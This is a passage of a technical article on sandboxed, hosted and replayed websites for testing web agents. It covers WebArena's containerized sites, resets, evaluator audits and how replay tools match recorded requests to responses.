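# Sandboxed and Replayed Websites for Testing Web Agents

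## What a test site for a web agent has to reproduce

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them through a browser to complete a task, such as comparing hotel prices, filing a job application or buying a kettle. Testers measure how well an agent does this on four kinds of website. A hosted application is real web software, with its own server and database, that the tester runs locally. A replay environment sends the browser recorded responses and has no working server behind it. A replica is a newly written, working imitation of a particular website, with its own data and logic. The live site is the public website itself.

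Hosted applications, replays and replicas stand in for live sites, so their value as tests depends on their fidelity, meaning how closely they match the live site in what it shows, how it responds, its timing and who else acts on it. A test site can do well on one of these and badly on another. Even a single purchase, in which an agent has to put a kettle in a shopping cart and check out, involves most of a website's components.

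### The agent's loop

The agent receives an observation of the current page, a language model picks an action, the browser carries it out, and the agent receives a new observation. This loop repeats until the agent issues a termination action or reaches a maximum number of steps (*Read More, Think More*, 2026). The maximum tends to be a few dozen. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early set of self-hosted test websites, allowed 30 steps, and *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of machine-generated sites, allowed 50.

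Web agents commonly observe a page in three forms. A screenshot is a grid of pixels. The Document Object Model (DOM) is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's HTML. The accessibility tree is a shorter version of the DOM in which each element has its role (such as link or button), its text and a few properties.

An agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and go back, as a person would with a mouse and keyboard. Zhou and colleagues number the elements on the page, so an agent that reads "[1582] Add to Cart" can reply with "click [1582]". *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), an Apple project that builds practice websites for agents, gives the agent only a screenshot and the page's address, and the agent has to specify the pixel to click.

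To buy the kettle, the agent opens the product page, clicks Add to Cart and sees that the cart icon now shows 1. It then opens the cart, goes to checkout, types an address and payment details, clicks Place Order, reads the confirmation and stops.

### What happens behind the page

When the agent opens the product page, the browser sends a request to the shop's server, and the server sends back a response. Both are messages in HTTP, the protocol for exchanging data on the web. A request names an address and a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, such as a form. The first response normally holds an HTML document, and the browser then requests the images, layout instructions and scripts that belong to it. Scripts are programs that run in the browser, and Mozilla's *Overview of HTTP* explains that they can fetch more material later and update the page in place.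 A single page may therefore depend on many exchanges, some of them well after it first appears.

HTTP is stateless, meaning it doesn't link one request to the next, which is a problem for shopping carts. Google's *What are cookies?* recounts how MCI, a telecoms company building a cart for one of the first online stores, took this problem to Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser maker Netscape, in 1994. His solution was the cookie, a small piece of text that the server sends to the browser and the browser returns with each later request. A shop's cookie usually holds an identifier rather than a list of products, and the server uses it to look up the cart in its own data store.

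A shop's state is stored in two places, the browser and the server. Browser state includes cookies and local storage, which holds more data than cookies and which page scripts can write to. According to Mozilla's *Using HTTP cookies*, local storage data is never sent to the server. Server state is the database of products, prices, stock, accounts and orders. A cart can be stored in either place. The sites that Kar and colleagues generate have no server program and keep the cart in local storage, but an order that a merchant will fill has to reach the server.

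On a typical shopping site, clicking Add to Cart makes a script send a POST request with the product's number, and the browser attaches the cookie. The server uses the cookie to find the cart, adds a row to its database and responds with the new count, which the script displays next to the cart icon. Checkout is a longer series of similar exchanges that includes address and payment checks and ends with a request that commits the order.

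Testers can copy this system with standard tools such as containers. A container packages a program with the libraries and files it needs and runs it apart from other software on the same machine. Every container started from the same image, a fixed template, begins in the same condition. The images that Zhou and colleagues distribute hold each website's code and its filled database.

HAR (HTTP Archive) is a JSON log of a browser session's requests and responses, which a browser's developer tools can export. WARC (Web ARChive) stores web resources with their HTTP headers for later replay, and web archives use it to preserve pages. Both formats record what passed between browser and server, but not the server's program or database, which a test site needs to reproduce a working shopping cart.

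### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually write all this down as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting on incomplete information. *AMBER* (2026), a paper on training agents for long web tasks, gives a full version, $(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state covers everything about the browser and the site that affects what happens next, including the database.
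- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the transition function, the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. It describes how the website and browser behave.
- $\Omega$ is the set of observations, and $O(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1})$ gives the probability of each observation in a given state.
- $R_t$ is the reward, 1 or 0.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

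The agent's policy $\pi$ picks each action based on the history $H_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ and is trained to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$. If the reward comes at most once, at the end, and $\gamma = 1$, this expected value is the probability that the agent completes the task. Published benchmark success rates are estimates of this probability.

The site is only partially observable, so different states can produce the same screenshot. The cart icon may show a 1 because the server has stored the kettle, or because a script updated the icon before sending a request that then failed. A tester would therefore like to compute the reward from the state itself. Zhou and colleagues do this for tasks that change a site, using programs that can query the website's database to check, for instance, that an order exists.

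The formalism also gives a fairly exact sense to "fidelity". Write $\mu(s_0)$ for the probability of each starting state. The probability of a particular run is then

$$\sum_{s_0,\dots,s_T} \mu(s_0)\,O(o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid H_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

The agent supplies only $\pi$, and the site supplies $\mu$, $P$ and $O$. If a test site matched the live site's $\mu$, $P$ and $O$, and the tester scored runs by the same rule, every agent would have the same expected score on both. No test site matches exactly, but it doesn't need to match everywhere. A broken returns page does no harm in a test of buying kettles if the agent never opens it. A different agent may open pages that earlier agents never did, so a test site can be faithful enough for one agent and not for another.

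Zhou and colleagues define the transition function $P$ as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Beyond Domains* (2026), a paper on reusing an agent's skills across websites, does the same "for simplicity", but adds that real web transitions may be random because of network latency, dynamic content or varying server responses. Determinism is a reasonable description of software on the tester's own machine, but an idealisation of a live shop.

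### Where a copy can go wrong

$O$ determines what the site shows, and the catalogue and prices enter through $\mu$. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026), a revision of a live-site benchmark, lists features that are common on real websites and often missing or scarce in simulated ones. These include elaborate date pickers, infinite scrolling, pop-ups, pages embedded in other pages, and canvas elements, where a script draws graphics outside the DOM. How much such a gap matters depends on what the agent reads. A copy that matches the shop pixel for pixel but has tidier underlying code is faithful for an agent that works from screenshots, but not for one that works from the accessibility tree.

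$P$ describes how the site responds to actions. Checkout has to reject the postcodes that the real shop rejects, and a coupon has to change the total. Reproducing these responses matters more for purchases than for lookups, because each step of a purchase depends on the state left by earlier steps. When Yuan and colleagues ran 14 model configurations on WebForge, average accuracy was 48.3% on consumer transactions and 56.9% on information retrieval. They attribute the difficulty of transactions to long chains of dependent steps, where one mistake can make the whole task fail. That seems plausible, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

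Timing and errors also belong to $P$, but the formalism handles them awkwardly. Its clock advances only when the agent acts, so a page that changes while the language model is still computing appears as randomness in the next transition. Test sites often remove this problem instead of modelling it. Kar and colleagues serve their generated sites locally and skip animations, which cuts the time per action from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds. This clearly helps training, but it also makes the agent less likely to look at the page before the cart icon has updated, click Add to Cart again and add the item twice. Yuan and colleagues describe controlled test sites as unrealistically "clean", without pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays, and argue that they overstate how robust agents are.

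A test site also has to reproduce the actions of other people and the site's defences against programs. Another customer can buy the last kettle while the agent is typing its address, and the merchant can change the price. The site may also try to keep programs out with rate limits or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that people are supposed to find easier than software does). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, a benchmark of 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, report that anti-bot and verification systems frequently blocked their agents. They also observed unnatural typing and missing mouse movement. The usual set of actions, $A$, doesn't include such details. "Type this text into that field" is a single action in $A$ however the keystrokes arrive, but a bot detector may respond to their rhythm, so two agents that choose the same actions can get different results on a site with such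 defences.

### The kettle on each kind of site

The purchase runs differently on each of the four:

- On a hosted application, the click reaches a working shop server, which stores the kettle, and later the order, in a real database. No merchant reads the order and nobody ships anything.
- On a replay, software looks through the recording for a response that fits the browser's request. If the person who made the recording bought a toaster, there may be no response for a kettle.
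- On a replica, code that someone wrote for the test puts the kettle in a cart and produces an order. Checkout works as far as the authors of that code imitated it.
- On the live site, the merchant's own server handles everything and the order is real unless the tester intervenes. Zhang and colleagues let the agent go all the way through checkout and block the final request before it reaches the server.

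These differences also affect scoring. The tester of a hosted shop can check the database for the order. Zhang and colleagues have no access to the merchant's database, and the blocked request never creates an order. They therefore have a language model judge the agent's run and the contents of the blocked request against those of a person who did the same task.

### Why testers want resets and isolation

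Suppose two agents take the kettle test in the same shop, under the same account. The first puts a kettle in the cart and gives up. The second then starts with that kettle in the cart, adds its own, buys both, and fails a check that expects one, even though it did nothing wrong. To compare agents, a tester needs to start each run from the same state $s_0$, which requires a reset, a way to return the site to that state.

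Containerized sites are simple to reset. Zhou and colleagues delete the running container and start a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute depending on the website. Tasks that only read information don't need a reset. A recording doesn't change when an agent uses it, so resetting a replayed site mainly means clearing the browser. If the site keeps its cart in local storage, it needs little more than a fresh browser profile.

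Isolation keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting real merchants and their customers, and keeps outside events, including other test runs, from affecting the agent. It is especially important during training. Kar and colleagues use 1,024 attempts in every training step, and few shops would accept that many unfinished checkouts.

Two runs that start from the same state can still differ, because language models commonly sample their output at random. Zhou and colleagues ran theirs at a high sampling temperature to encourage exploration. If the site is fixed and deterministic, any difference between runs comes from the agent.

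A tester controls much less on a live site. Zhang and colleagues launch Chrome with a fresh profile for their runs, which clears the browser state but not the server state. Akkil and colleagues note that the test's location, the time of day and temporary changes on the server can all alter an agent's result. They also audited WebVoyager, a live-site benchmark, and found that more than 75 of its 643 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Later testers moved the dates forward, often without saying how. This can change the task, since a hotel search for eight months ahead can require many more clicks through a calendar than one for next week.

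## The case for hosting real web applications in containers

Much of the later work on hosted applications builds on WebArena, and the case for them is still largely the one Zhou and colleagues made in that paper in 2023. They wanted an environment that was both authentic and reproducible, and they thought earlier ones gave up one or the other. Simplified practice sites had only a fraction of a real site's functions. Collections of saved pages limited an agent to the pages visited during collection. Live sites were authentic, but CAPTCHAs, unpredictable content changes and new configurations "obstruct a fair comparison across different systems over time".

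Zhou and colleagues took open-source software that working websites run on, filled it with data from real sites, and packed both into containers that always start in the same state. They also check whether the agent achieved its goal, for instance by looking inside the code repository it had to edit. Many earlier benchmarks instead compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalises an agent that gets to the right result by a different route.

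Real applications work even in places the testers never thought about. In WebArena's shop, the wish list and comparison buttons next to Add to Cart work whether or not a task needs them. An agent can leave the expected path, make a mistake three pages deep and recover from it, as it could on a live shop. Other researchers can also write new tests for the same sites without rebuilding them. VisualWebArena, a 2024 companion benchmark, uses the same hosting for tasks that depend on images, and others have used WebArena's sites to test agents on longer chores (WebChoreArena), injected faults and staged attacks.

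### The sites and their data

To decide what to host, Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories. The four most prominent were shops, forums, collaborative software development, and content management, which here means the back office of an online store. The sample comes from a small group of computer scientists, which may explain why one of the four sites is a tool for programmers.

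The shop runs on Magento, an open-source e-commerce platform, and has about 90,000 products with prices, options, images and reviews. Part of this data comes from Amazon through an earlier benchmark called WebShop. The admin panel is Magento's own and uses the sample data from Magento's official guide. The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source program similar to Reddit, and has 127,390 posts from 95 subreddits. The code-hosting site runs the actual GitLab software and has 300 repositories. Most are popular, but some come from the least-starred tenth to include small personal projects.

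The map uses OpenStreetMap and covers only the north-eastern United States because of limited storage. Zhou and colleagues picked forum sections about cities in the same region so that a task could require both the map and the forum. They also host the user manuals for GitLab and Magento, and an offline copy of English Wikipedia, which they serve with Kiwix.

Each of the four main sites has a user with a history. The shopper has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and the GitLab user maintains several popular projects. A question like "When was the last time I bought shampoo" therefore has one fixed answer, which it wouldn't have on a live account that somebody still uses.

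All this takes up a lot of disk space. ServiceNow's *Environments*, part of the documentation for a revised version of WebArena that the software company ServiceNow publishes, gives the size of the original images and of smaller ones that its developers made:

| Site | Software | Port | Original image | Smaller image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magento | 7770 | 117 GB | 13.3 GB |
| Shop admin panel | Magento | 7780 | 19.9 GB | 2.9 GB |
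| Forum | Postmill | 9999 | 107 GB | 8.41 GB |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 8023 | 155 GB | 31.6 GB |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | 3030 | not given | 3.28 GB, plus a download of about 60 GB |
| Encyclopedia | Wikipedia copy | 8888 | not given | 115 MB, plus a download of about 100 GB |

The four original images with known sizes add up to about 400 GB, and their smaller versions to about 56 GB.

### Starting, connecting and resetting the sites

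A tester who wants to run these sites goes through roughly the following steps:

1. Load the images. Zhou and colleagues distribute theirs for Docker, a widely used container system, with one image per website.
2. Start a container from each image and map its ports. A port is a number that tells a machine which program should get an incoming request. The shop's server listens on port 80 inside its container, and the start command connects this to port 7770 on the tester's machine, where the browser can reach it.
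3. Set the base URL. Magento writes its own full address into links and redirects, so the tester has to supply the address that the browser will use. If it's wrong, the first page may load and the next click may lead nowhere.
4. Tell the benchmark where the sites are. According to the README of WebArena's code, the tester sets one address per site and then runs a script that generates a configuration file for every task.
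5. Store the logins. Another script logs in to each site and saves the resulting cookies. The browser loads them at the start of a task, so the agent begins as a logged-in user.
6. After a task that changes something, delete the container and start a new one. This can also wipe the server's record of who has logged in, in which case the tester has to repeat step 5.

Steps 3 and 6 normally require access to the container system itself, which some managed cloud services don't allow. ServiceNow's *Environment Control* describes a small control server that runs inside each container next to the website and removes the need for that access. A test program can send this server an HTTP request to check whether the site is ready, change its configuration or reset it.

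### How one run can spoil another

Agents that share a hosted site share its whole database, so one run can affect the next in more ways than leaving a kettle in the cart. One WebArena task is to delete all reviews by a particular scammer, and another is to find which customer has cancelled the most orders. If an agent cancels some orders by mistake, the right answer to the second task can change while the reference answer stays the same. A later agent that reads the page correctly is then marked wrong. The same agent's total score can also change if the tester runs the tasks in a different order.

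The checks can go wrong in the same way. In one forum task, the agent must post a question about New York, and the check searches the latest post for that question. If a second agent posts from the same account before the check runs, the check may well examine the wrong post.

Even a read-only task can leave the site changed, since a confused agent can click Delete when it only had to count something.

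The problem gets worse in training, where many agents work at once. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for running many copies of a hosted site, gives the example of an earlier training project, WebAgent-R1. In that project, agents shared one server and could find each other's products in the cart. When agents share a site this way, its responses to one agent depend on what the others are doing. The site is then no longer deterministic for any single agent, and the training signal rewards or penalises each agent for the others' actions as well as its own.

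The clean solution is to give every run its own copy of the site. Separate accounts take fewer resources and keep the shopping carts separate, but they don't help when two agents edit the same product or when a question concerns the whole store.

### What a copy costs

Containers on one machine can share an image, so a hundred shops need only one copy of the 117 GB. The main obstacle is how much each new container writes to disk. Docker's usual storage copies a whole file as soon as a container changes any part of it, and the shop changes a file of several gigabytes every time it starts.

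Lu and colleagues found that each new Docker container for WebArena's shop needed 6.78 GiB of storage and took 9.0 seconds to launch. They switched to Incus, another container system, on top of a file system that copies only the changed blocks of a file. Storage per container fell to 28 MiB and launch time to 1.8 seconds, while memory use rose slightly, from 1.63 to 1.74 GiB. They report that one large machine, with 128 virtual processors and a tebibyte of memory, can run more than 200 of these shops.

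If each of the 1,024 attempts in one of Kar and colleagues' training steps started a fresh WebArena shop, Docker would write about 6.8 TiB per step and Incus about 28 GiB.

Reported launch times can understate how long a site takes to become usable, though. Lu and colleagues advertise "sub-second startup", but their average is 1.78 seconds, measured after warming up the disk cache. A launched container may also need more time before it can serve pages. An earlier version of ServiceNow's *Environments* gives two to three minutes for the forum's first start, while it unpacks its data.

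Ordinary testing is much less demanding. Zhou and colleagues report that a reset takes up to a minute. At that speed, resetting one site after each of WebArena's 812 tasks would add about 13.5 hours to a full run. At Lu and colleagues' Docker speed, it would add about two hours. Zhou and colleagues consider the reset time small compared with the time the language model takes, which seems fair for two hours but a bit optimistic for 13.5.

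Incus can also copy a container while it is running. A tester could let an agent fill its cart, copy the shop at that moment, and try ten different next actions from the same state, which isn't possible with a live shop. Lu and colleagues suggest using such copies in training to identify which action changed the outcome.

### The original checks and the scores of 2023

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, such as "create an account on one site that matches my account on another". Only 5.9% of the tasks need more than one site.

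For questions, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. Some tasks require an identical answer, such as the name "Samantha Jones". Others require the answer to contain certain strings, such as a name and an email address. For the rest, GPT-4 judges whether the two answers mean the same thing, as "2h58min" and "2:58" do. Zhou and colleagues compared 40 of GPT-4's judgments with their own, and 39 matched.

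For tasks that involve navigating or changing something, a short program checks the browser's current address, part of a page or the result of a database query for the required content. When the task is to open the merge requests assigned to the user, the browser has to end up at the address of the page that lists them. In the New York task, the post has to be in the "nyc" section and contain "a car in NYC".

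Some tasks are impossible on purpose, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish. The expected answer to these is "N/A".

The best agent in the final paper, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, up from 10.59% in the first preprint by Zhou and colleagues. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. These scores are now out of date, and the GPT-4 result depended on one sentence in the prompt, which told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With that sentence, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70%. Zhou and colleagues raised the score to 14.41% by deleting it.

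Scores have since risen a great deal. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to present web pages to an agent, reports 67.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 789 of the tasks. The same model scored 57.8%, 57.5% and 26.4% with three other interfaces. A WebArena score therefore depends on the interface as well as the model. It also depends on the step limit and the checks. Kim and colleagues used revised checks, so their result isn't directly comparable with 14.41% or with the human score.

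### The audit of all 812 tasks

A fixed site gives every agent the same pages, but annotation errors can still make the scores wrong. WebArena's developers checked the whole dataset in October 2023 and fixed the annotation bugs they spotted. According to the README, they expected no major updates after that.

Two years later, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues audited all 812 tasks again. Their paper, *WebArena Verified* (2025), keeps the containerized sites but repairs checks that didn't fit their tasks and clarifies ambiguous instructions. The original checks could reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. An exact comparison rejects "The customer is Samantha Jones" because of the extra words. A check that only looks for a string accepts a list of every customer's email address if it includes the right one.

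The revised benchmark asks the agent for a structured answer and compares it by data type. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* works through task 108, which asks for the monthly number of successful orders from January to May 2023. The agent looks this up in the shop's admin panel and returns a short JSON file with the following contents:

- the type of work it did, which is retrieving data (the alternatives are changing data and navigating)
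- a status, which is success or one of several error codes that replace the old "N/A"
- the data itself, which in the sample run is Jan 12, Feb 7, March 5, April 9 and May 5

The sample answer abbreviates two months and spells out the others. A plain comparison with "January" and "February" would reject it. The new evaluator treats the field as a month, converts every spelling to the same form, turns the counts into numbers, and then requires an exact match. It doesn't use a language model, so the same answer always gets the same score.

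The first field catches a different kind of error. ServiceNow describes an agent that has to retrieve data but only opens the page containing it. The original evaluator passed the agent for reaching the right page, while the new one fails it because the agent reports navigating rather than retrieving.

For task 108 the evaluator checks only the JSON file, so an agent that guessed the five numbers would pass. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has one check on the answer, and some tasks, mostly those that navigate or change data, also have checks on the network traffic recorded in a HAR log of the run. In task 44, for example, the agent must open its to-do list on GitLab, and the evaluator checks that the browser requested "/dashboard/todos".

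ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* says that a check on network events can also cover details such as the contents of a submitted form, the server's status code and the page that a request came from. It can ignore parts of a request that change on every visit, such as a timestamp or session token. Many of the original checks looked for a particular element on the page and could break when the layout changed.

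### Re-scoring a run without the site

The JSON file and the HAR log are ordinary files, so a tester can rescore an old run with corrected rules without starting a container. Other researchers can check a published score the same way if they have the files.

ServiceNow's welcome page calls this "network trace replay", a confusing name because the evaluator reads a log of what one agent did and doesn't replay the site. The log can't show what would have happened if the agent had clicked on something else, and other agents can't use it as a test site. Somebody also has to run the agent on the hosted sites first to produce the log.

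According to ServiceNow's documentation, network checks also can't confirm the page's appearance, its text or the state of its scripts. For a purchase, the log shows that the browser submitted an order and that the server returned status 200, the code for success, but a server can send that code with a page that reports a failed payment.

*WebArena Verified* says that it verifies backend state for tasks that change data. According to the documentation, the network check is the only tool in the public version for inspecting traces, and it works with addresses, headers, form contents and status codes. The public version therefore seems to infer database changes from the traffic rather than check the database directly. Direct database access is one reason to host the applications, and this design gives up some of it in exchange for a kind of check that works on every site and still works after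 a site is redesigned.

### How far off the old scores were

*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives (completed tasks that the evaluator counts as failures), based on a single baseline agent.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a selection of tasks from WebArena. They ran each task in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the relevant procedures. They scored the runs with the original WebArena evaluator, then had people review every failed run using the state of the site, screenshots and the agent's answer.

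| Setting | Original score | Score after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 29.70% | 35.15% |
| 15 steps, guide | 29.70% | 36.97% |
| 25 steps, no guide | 26.06% | 34.55% |
| 25 steps, guide | 30.91% | 38.18% |

The reviewers found 47 successes that the evaluator had missed, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. Typical misses were correct answers in the wrong format and real changes to a site that the final rule didn't detect.

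The evaluator's errors weren't spread evenly across agents, so they also distorted comparisons, and the evaluator didn't rank agents correctly. On the original scores, the agent without a guide appears to do 3.6 points worse when the limit is raised from 15 to 25 steps. After the review, the difference is a single task.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so they would not have found tasks that the evaluator wrongly passed, and the true scores could be somewhat lower than their corrected ones. They also tested the original evaluator, so their audit supports repairing it but doesn't show how well the repaired version works. Most failures were real. In the best setting, 102 of the 165 runs still failed after review, and common causes were scrolling back and forth, stopping the search too early and leaving forms unfinished.

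### Missing files and changing versions

Hosted sites are reproducible only as long as somebody distributes their files. Kim and colleagues left out 23 of the 812 tasks because they couldn't download the Wikipedia data. This had little effect on their score of 67.9%, which would have been about 66% if the agent had failed all 23 tasks and about 69% if it had completed them. But the benchmark was only three years old at the time, and the missing file was one of its largest.

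Versions differ in other ways too. The WebArena paper says that its Wikipedia copy goes up to May 2023, but the file name in the README is dated May 2022. *WebArena Verified* also offers a "Hard" subset for cheaper testing. This subset has 137 tasks according to the paper's abstract and 258 according to ServiceNow's documentation, so anyone who reports a score on it should say which version they used.

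### What hosted sites leave out

Zhou and colleagues describe most of their sites as "virtually identical to their open-web counterparts". This is fair for GitLab, since the test site runs the same software as the public one. It's less convincing for the forum, which runs on Postmill rather than Reddit's software, and for the shop, which runs on Magento rather than Amazon's. An agent that does well on the test shop has shown that it can use one online shop, but it may not do as well on the one its user needs.

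The images freeze the software along with the data. Researchers can therefore compare an agent from 2026 with one from 2023, but the newer agent is working with interfaces that are at least three years old. ServiceNow's network checks don't depend on page layout, which should make updates easier. Even so, scores from before and after an update would not be strictly comparable.

Hosted sites have no CAPTCHAs or bot detectors unless the tester adds them, which Zhou and colleagues count as an advantage. It is an advantage when testing how well an agent can plan and navigate. But it leaves untested whether the agent can buy something on the open web, where verification systems frequently blocked the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Some hosted software comes with mild defences, which testers may remove. ServiceNow's earlier slim version of the forum removes the rate limits on submissions,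 although ServiceNow also writes "All functionality preserved" on the same page. An agent that posts too fast would therefore run into trouble only on the unmodified forum.

The sites also have no other active users. The forum's database contains 661,781 users, but none of them will reply to the agent's posts. No other customer buys the last item in stock, and no merchant changes a price during checkout. This follows from the decision to fix the state, because activity the tester doesn't control would make runs differ. A compromise would be to script customers who do the same thing in every run, but the scripts would include only behavior the tester thought of.

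The small number of sites is the easiest limit to fix, and *WebArena-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, partly addresses it with 20 self-hosted applications in six categories. It runs each of its 300 tasks in isolation, and some tasks require agents to understand audio or video. The best agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps, and no open-source model completed more than 27.7%.

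With twenty applications, it is harder for an agent to do well by knowing only a few interfaces. This is a concern with WebArena, because developers have had three years to tune their agents to its six sites. Coverage of each application is fairly thin, at 15 tasks on average. Testers also can only host software that they can obtain and run. Banks, airlines and large marketplaces don't release their server code, so this kind of benchmark can't include their sites.

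## The case for replaying recorded web traffic

A website sends the layout, text, pictures and scripts of its pages to anyone who opens them, even if it never releases its server code. A replay environment saves this material and later serves it to an agent from the tester's own machine. The agent therefore works with the site's real page code and content, including obstacles such as awkward date pickers and cookie banners that cover half the page.

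Replay also keeps the agent away from the real site. The agent can click Place Order a thousand times without any merchant receiving an order. Since agents can't change the recording, hundreds of them can use it at once.

Adding a site takes only one recording. *TRACE*, an unreviewed draft that describes an open-source recording tool, reports that it took less than 40 minutes to collect six tasks on websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Airbnb. Each recording takes up tens to hundreds of megabytes, compared with 117 GB for WebArena's original shop image. The draft also cites roughly 3,000 person-hours for TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace for testing agents. That comparison overstates the time recording saves, since those hours also covered a full suite of tasks and the programs that score them. Even so, a tester who can add a site in ten minutes can cover far more of the web than one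 who has to find, fill and maintain a server for each site.

### From timing browsers to testing agents

Replaying recorded web traffic is older than today's web agents. Chromium's *Web Page Replay* is a program for measuring Chrome's speed. Two versions of a browser are hard to compare on a live news site because the site changes between measurements. With a replay, both versions load the same saved page.

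The tester starts the program in record mode, opens the pages in Chrome and then stops the program, leaving an archive file of the recording. In replay mode, the program answers Chrome's requests from that file. In both modes, a Chrome setting redirects web traffic to the program on the tester's machine. The program can't present the real site's security certificate, so it uses its own, and the tester starts Chrome with an option to accept it. An older Chromium guide calls for a Mac with OS X 10.6, which suggests the program dates from around 2010. The guide also explains how to simulate delays and lost packets, so a replayed site doesn't have to load unnaturally fast.

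*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to web agents. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to find the answers on real websites with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers cached the HTTP traffic to create a "reproducible offline approximation" of each site for training and testing agents.

In 2011, Andrica and Candea described a tool in *WaRR* that records a user's clicks and keystrokes instead of traffic, and repeats them on the web application itself. They objected to traffic logs because a log doesn't show which requests the user caused and which the page made by itself while loading. That was a serious drawback for them because they wanted to reproduce bugs. It matters less for testing an agent, which supplies its own clicks. But the agent's clicks will differ from those of the person who made the recording, and so will some of the requests.

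### Matching requests to responses

A recording is a list of requests, each with its response. When the agent's browser sends a new request, the replay tool has to choose which recorded response to return. Most of the difficulty of replay is in this step, called request matching. The file format makes little difference. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how accurately recordings preserve websites, notes that the HAR and WARC formats hold largely the same information, although WARC avoids storing duplicates.

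A typical replay tool works as follows:

1. Record a session. A person or an agent does a task on the live site while a program saves every request and response. Kar and colleagues use Playwright, a library for controlling browsers.
2. Index the responses. The tool files each response under a key that it computes from the request's method, address, headers and body.
3. Strip volatile parameters, such as timestamps and session tokens, which change on every visit. The tool leaves them out of the key both when it files a response and when it looks one up.
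4. Look for a recorded request with exactly the same key.
5. If there is none, try looser rules. Kar and colleagues use several levels of fallback. The tool in *TRACE* compares paths and query strings character by character. If several candidates remain, a language model can choose one, and the tool saves the choice so that later runs get the same response.
6. If nothing fits, treat the request as a cache miss.

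The key in steps 2 to 4 can be written as

$$\text{key}(r) = (\text{method},\ \text{host and path},\ q \setminus V_q,\ h \setminus V_h,\ b \setminus V_b),$$

where $q$, $h$ and $b$ are the request's query parameters, headers and body fields, and $V_q$, $V_h$ and $V_b$ are the ones that the rules list as volatile. The tool answers a new request $r$ with the response to a recorded request $r'$ if $\text{key}(r) = \text{key}(r')$.

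### A request whose session token changes

Suppose a shop's script generates a random session token for each new browser and attaches the token and the time in seconds to every request. Someone records the purchase of a kettle, and a year later an agent clicks Add to Cart on the same kettle in the replay.

| Part of the request | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | POST /cart/add | POST /cart/add |
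| Session token | sid=8f3a | sid=c07e |
| Time | t=1759312800 | t=1790848800 |
| Body | product=4471, qty=1 | product=4471, qty=1 |

A literal comparison of the two requests fails because the token and the time differ. If the rules list "sid" and "t" as volatile, both requests have the same key, which consists of the method, path, product 4471 and quantity 1. The tool then returns the recorded response, which contains the new item count, and the page's script displays a 1 next to the cart icon.

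The rules can also strip too much. If they ignored the request body, an agent that added a toaster would get the response for the kettle. Looser matching carries the same risk, since two addresses ending in "product=4471" and "product=4472" differ by one character but may lead to different products. These false matches are harder to notice than misses because the page loads normally, but with the wrong content.

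A replayed page contains the server's token from the recording, so the browser sends that token back and the request matches the recorded one. Problems come mainly from values the browser generates and from cookies it received before the recording began.

No set of rules for matching requests to recorded responses can handle a request that should get different answers at different times. "GET /cart" should return an empty cart before a kettle is added and a cart containing the kettle afterwards, but the two requests may be identical. A tool can return the recorded responses in their original order, but the order no longer matches once an agent checks its cart one more time than the person who made the recording did.

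### When no response matches

The simplest way to handle a miss is to return an error. According to Chromium's older guide, its tool serves a 404, the code for a missing page. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from WARC recordings, also displays an error. This keeps the test isolated, but the agent may see a broken page that the live site would not have shown.

The tool can also return a synthetic response written by the tester or a program. Kar and colleagues do this for requests that a task doesn't depend on, such as those to analytics services, which count visitors. A script on the page may wait for a reply before it continues, but almost any reply will do. A task may depend on a price or search result, however, and a tester who writes enough of those responses ends up building a replica of the site.

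The last option is to fetch the response from the live site. The tool in *TRACE* can do this, but only if the tester switches it on. This leaves fewer pages broken, but the test is no longer isolated from the live site. If the missed request submits an order or posts a message, the real site may carry it out. The tool can also restore the recorded cookies, so the site may treat the agent as the logged-in person who made the recording. Current content also gets mixed with old content, so the agent may see last year's cart with today's prices, and two runs on different days can give different results.

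### Fixing the clock and the random numbers

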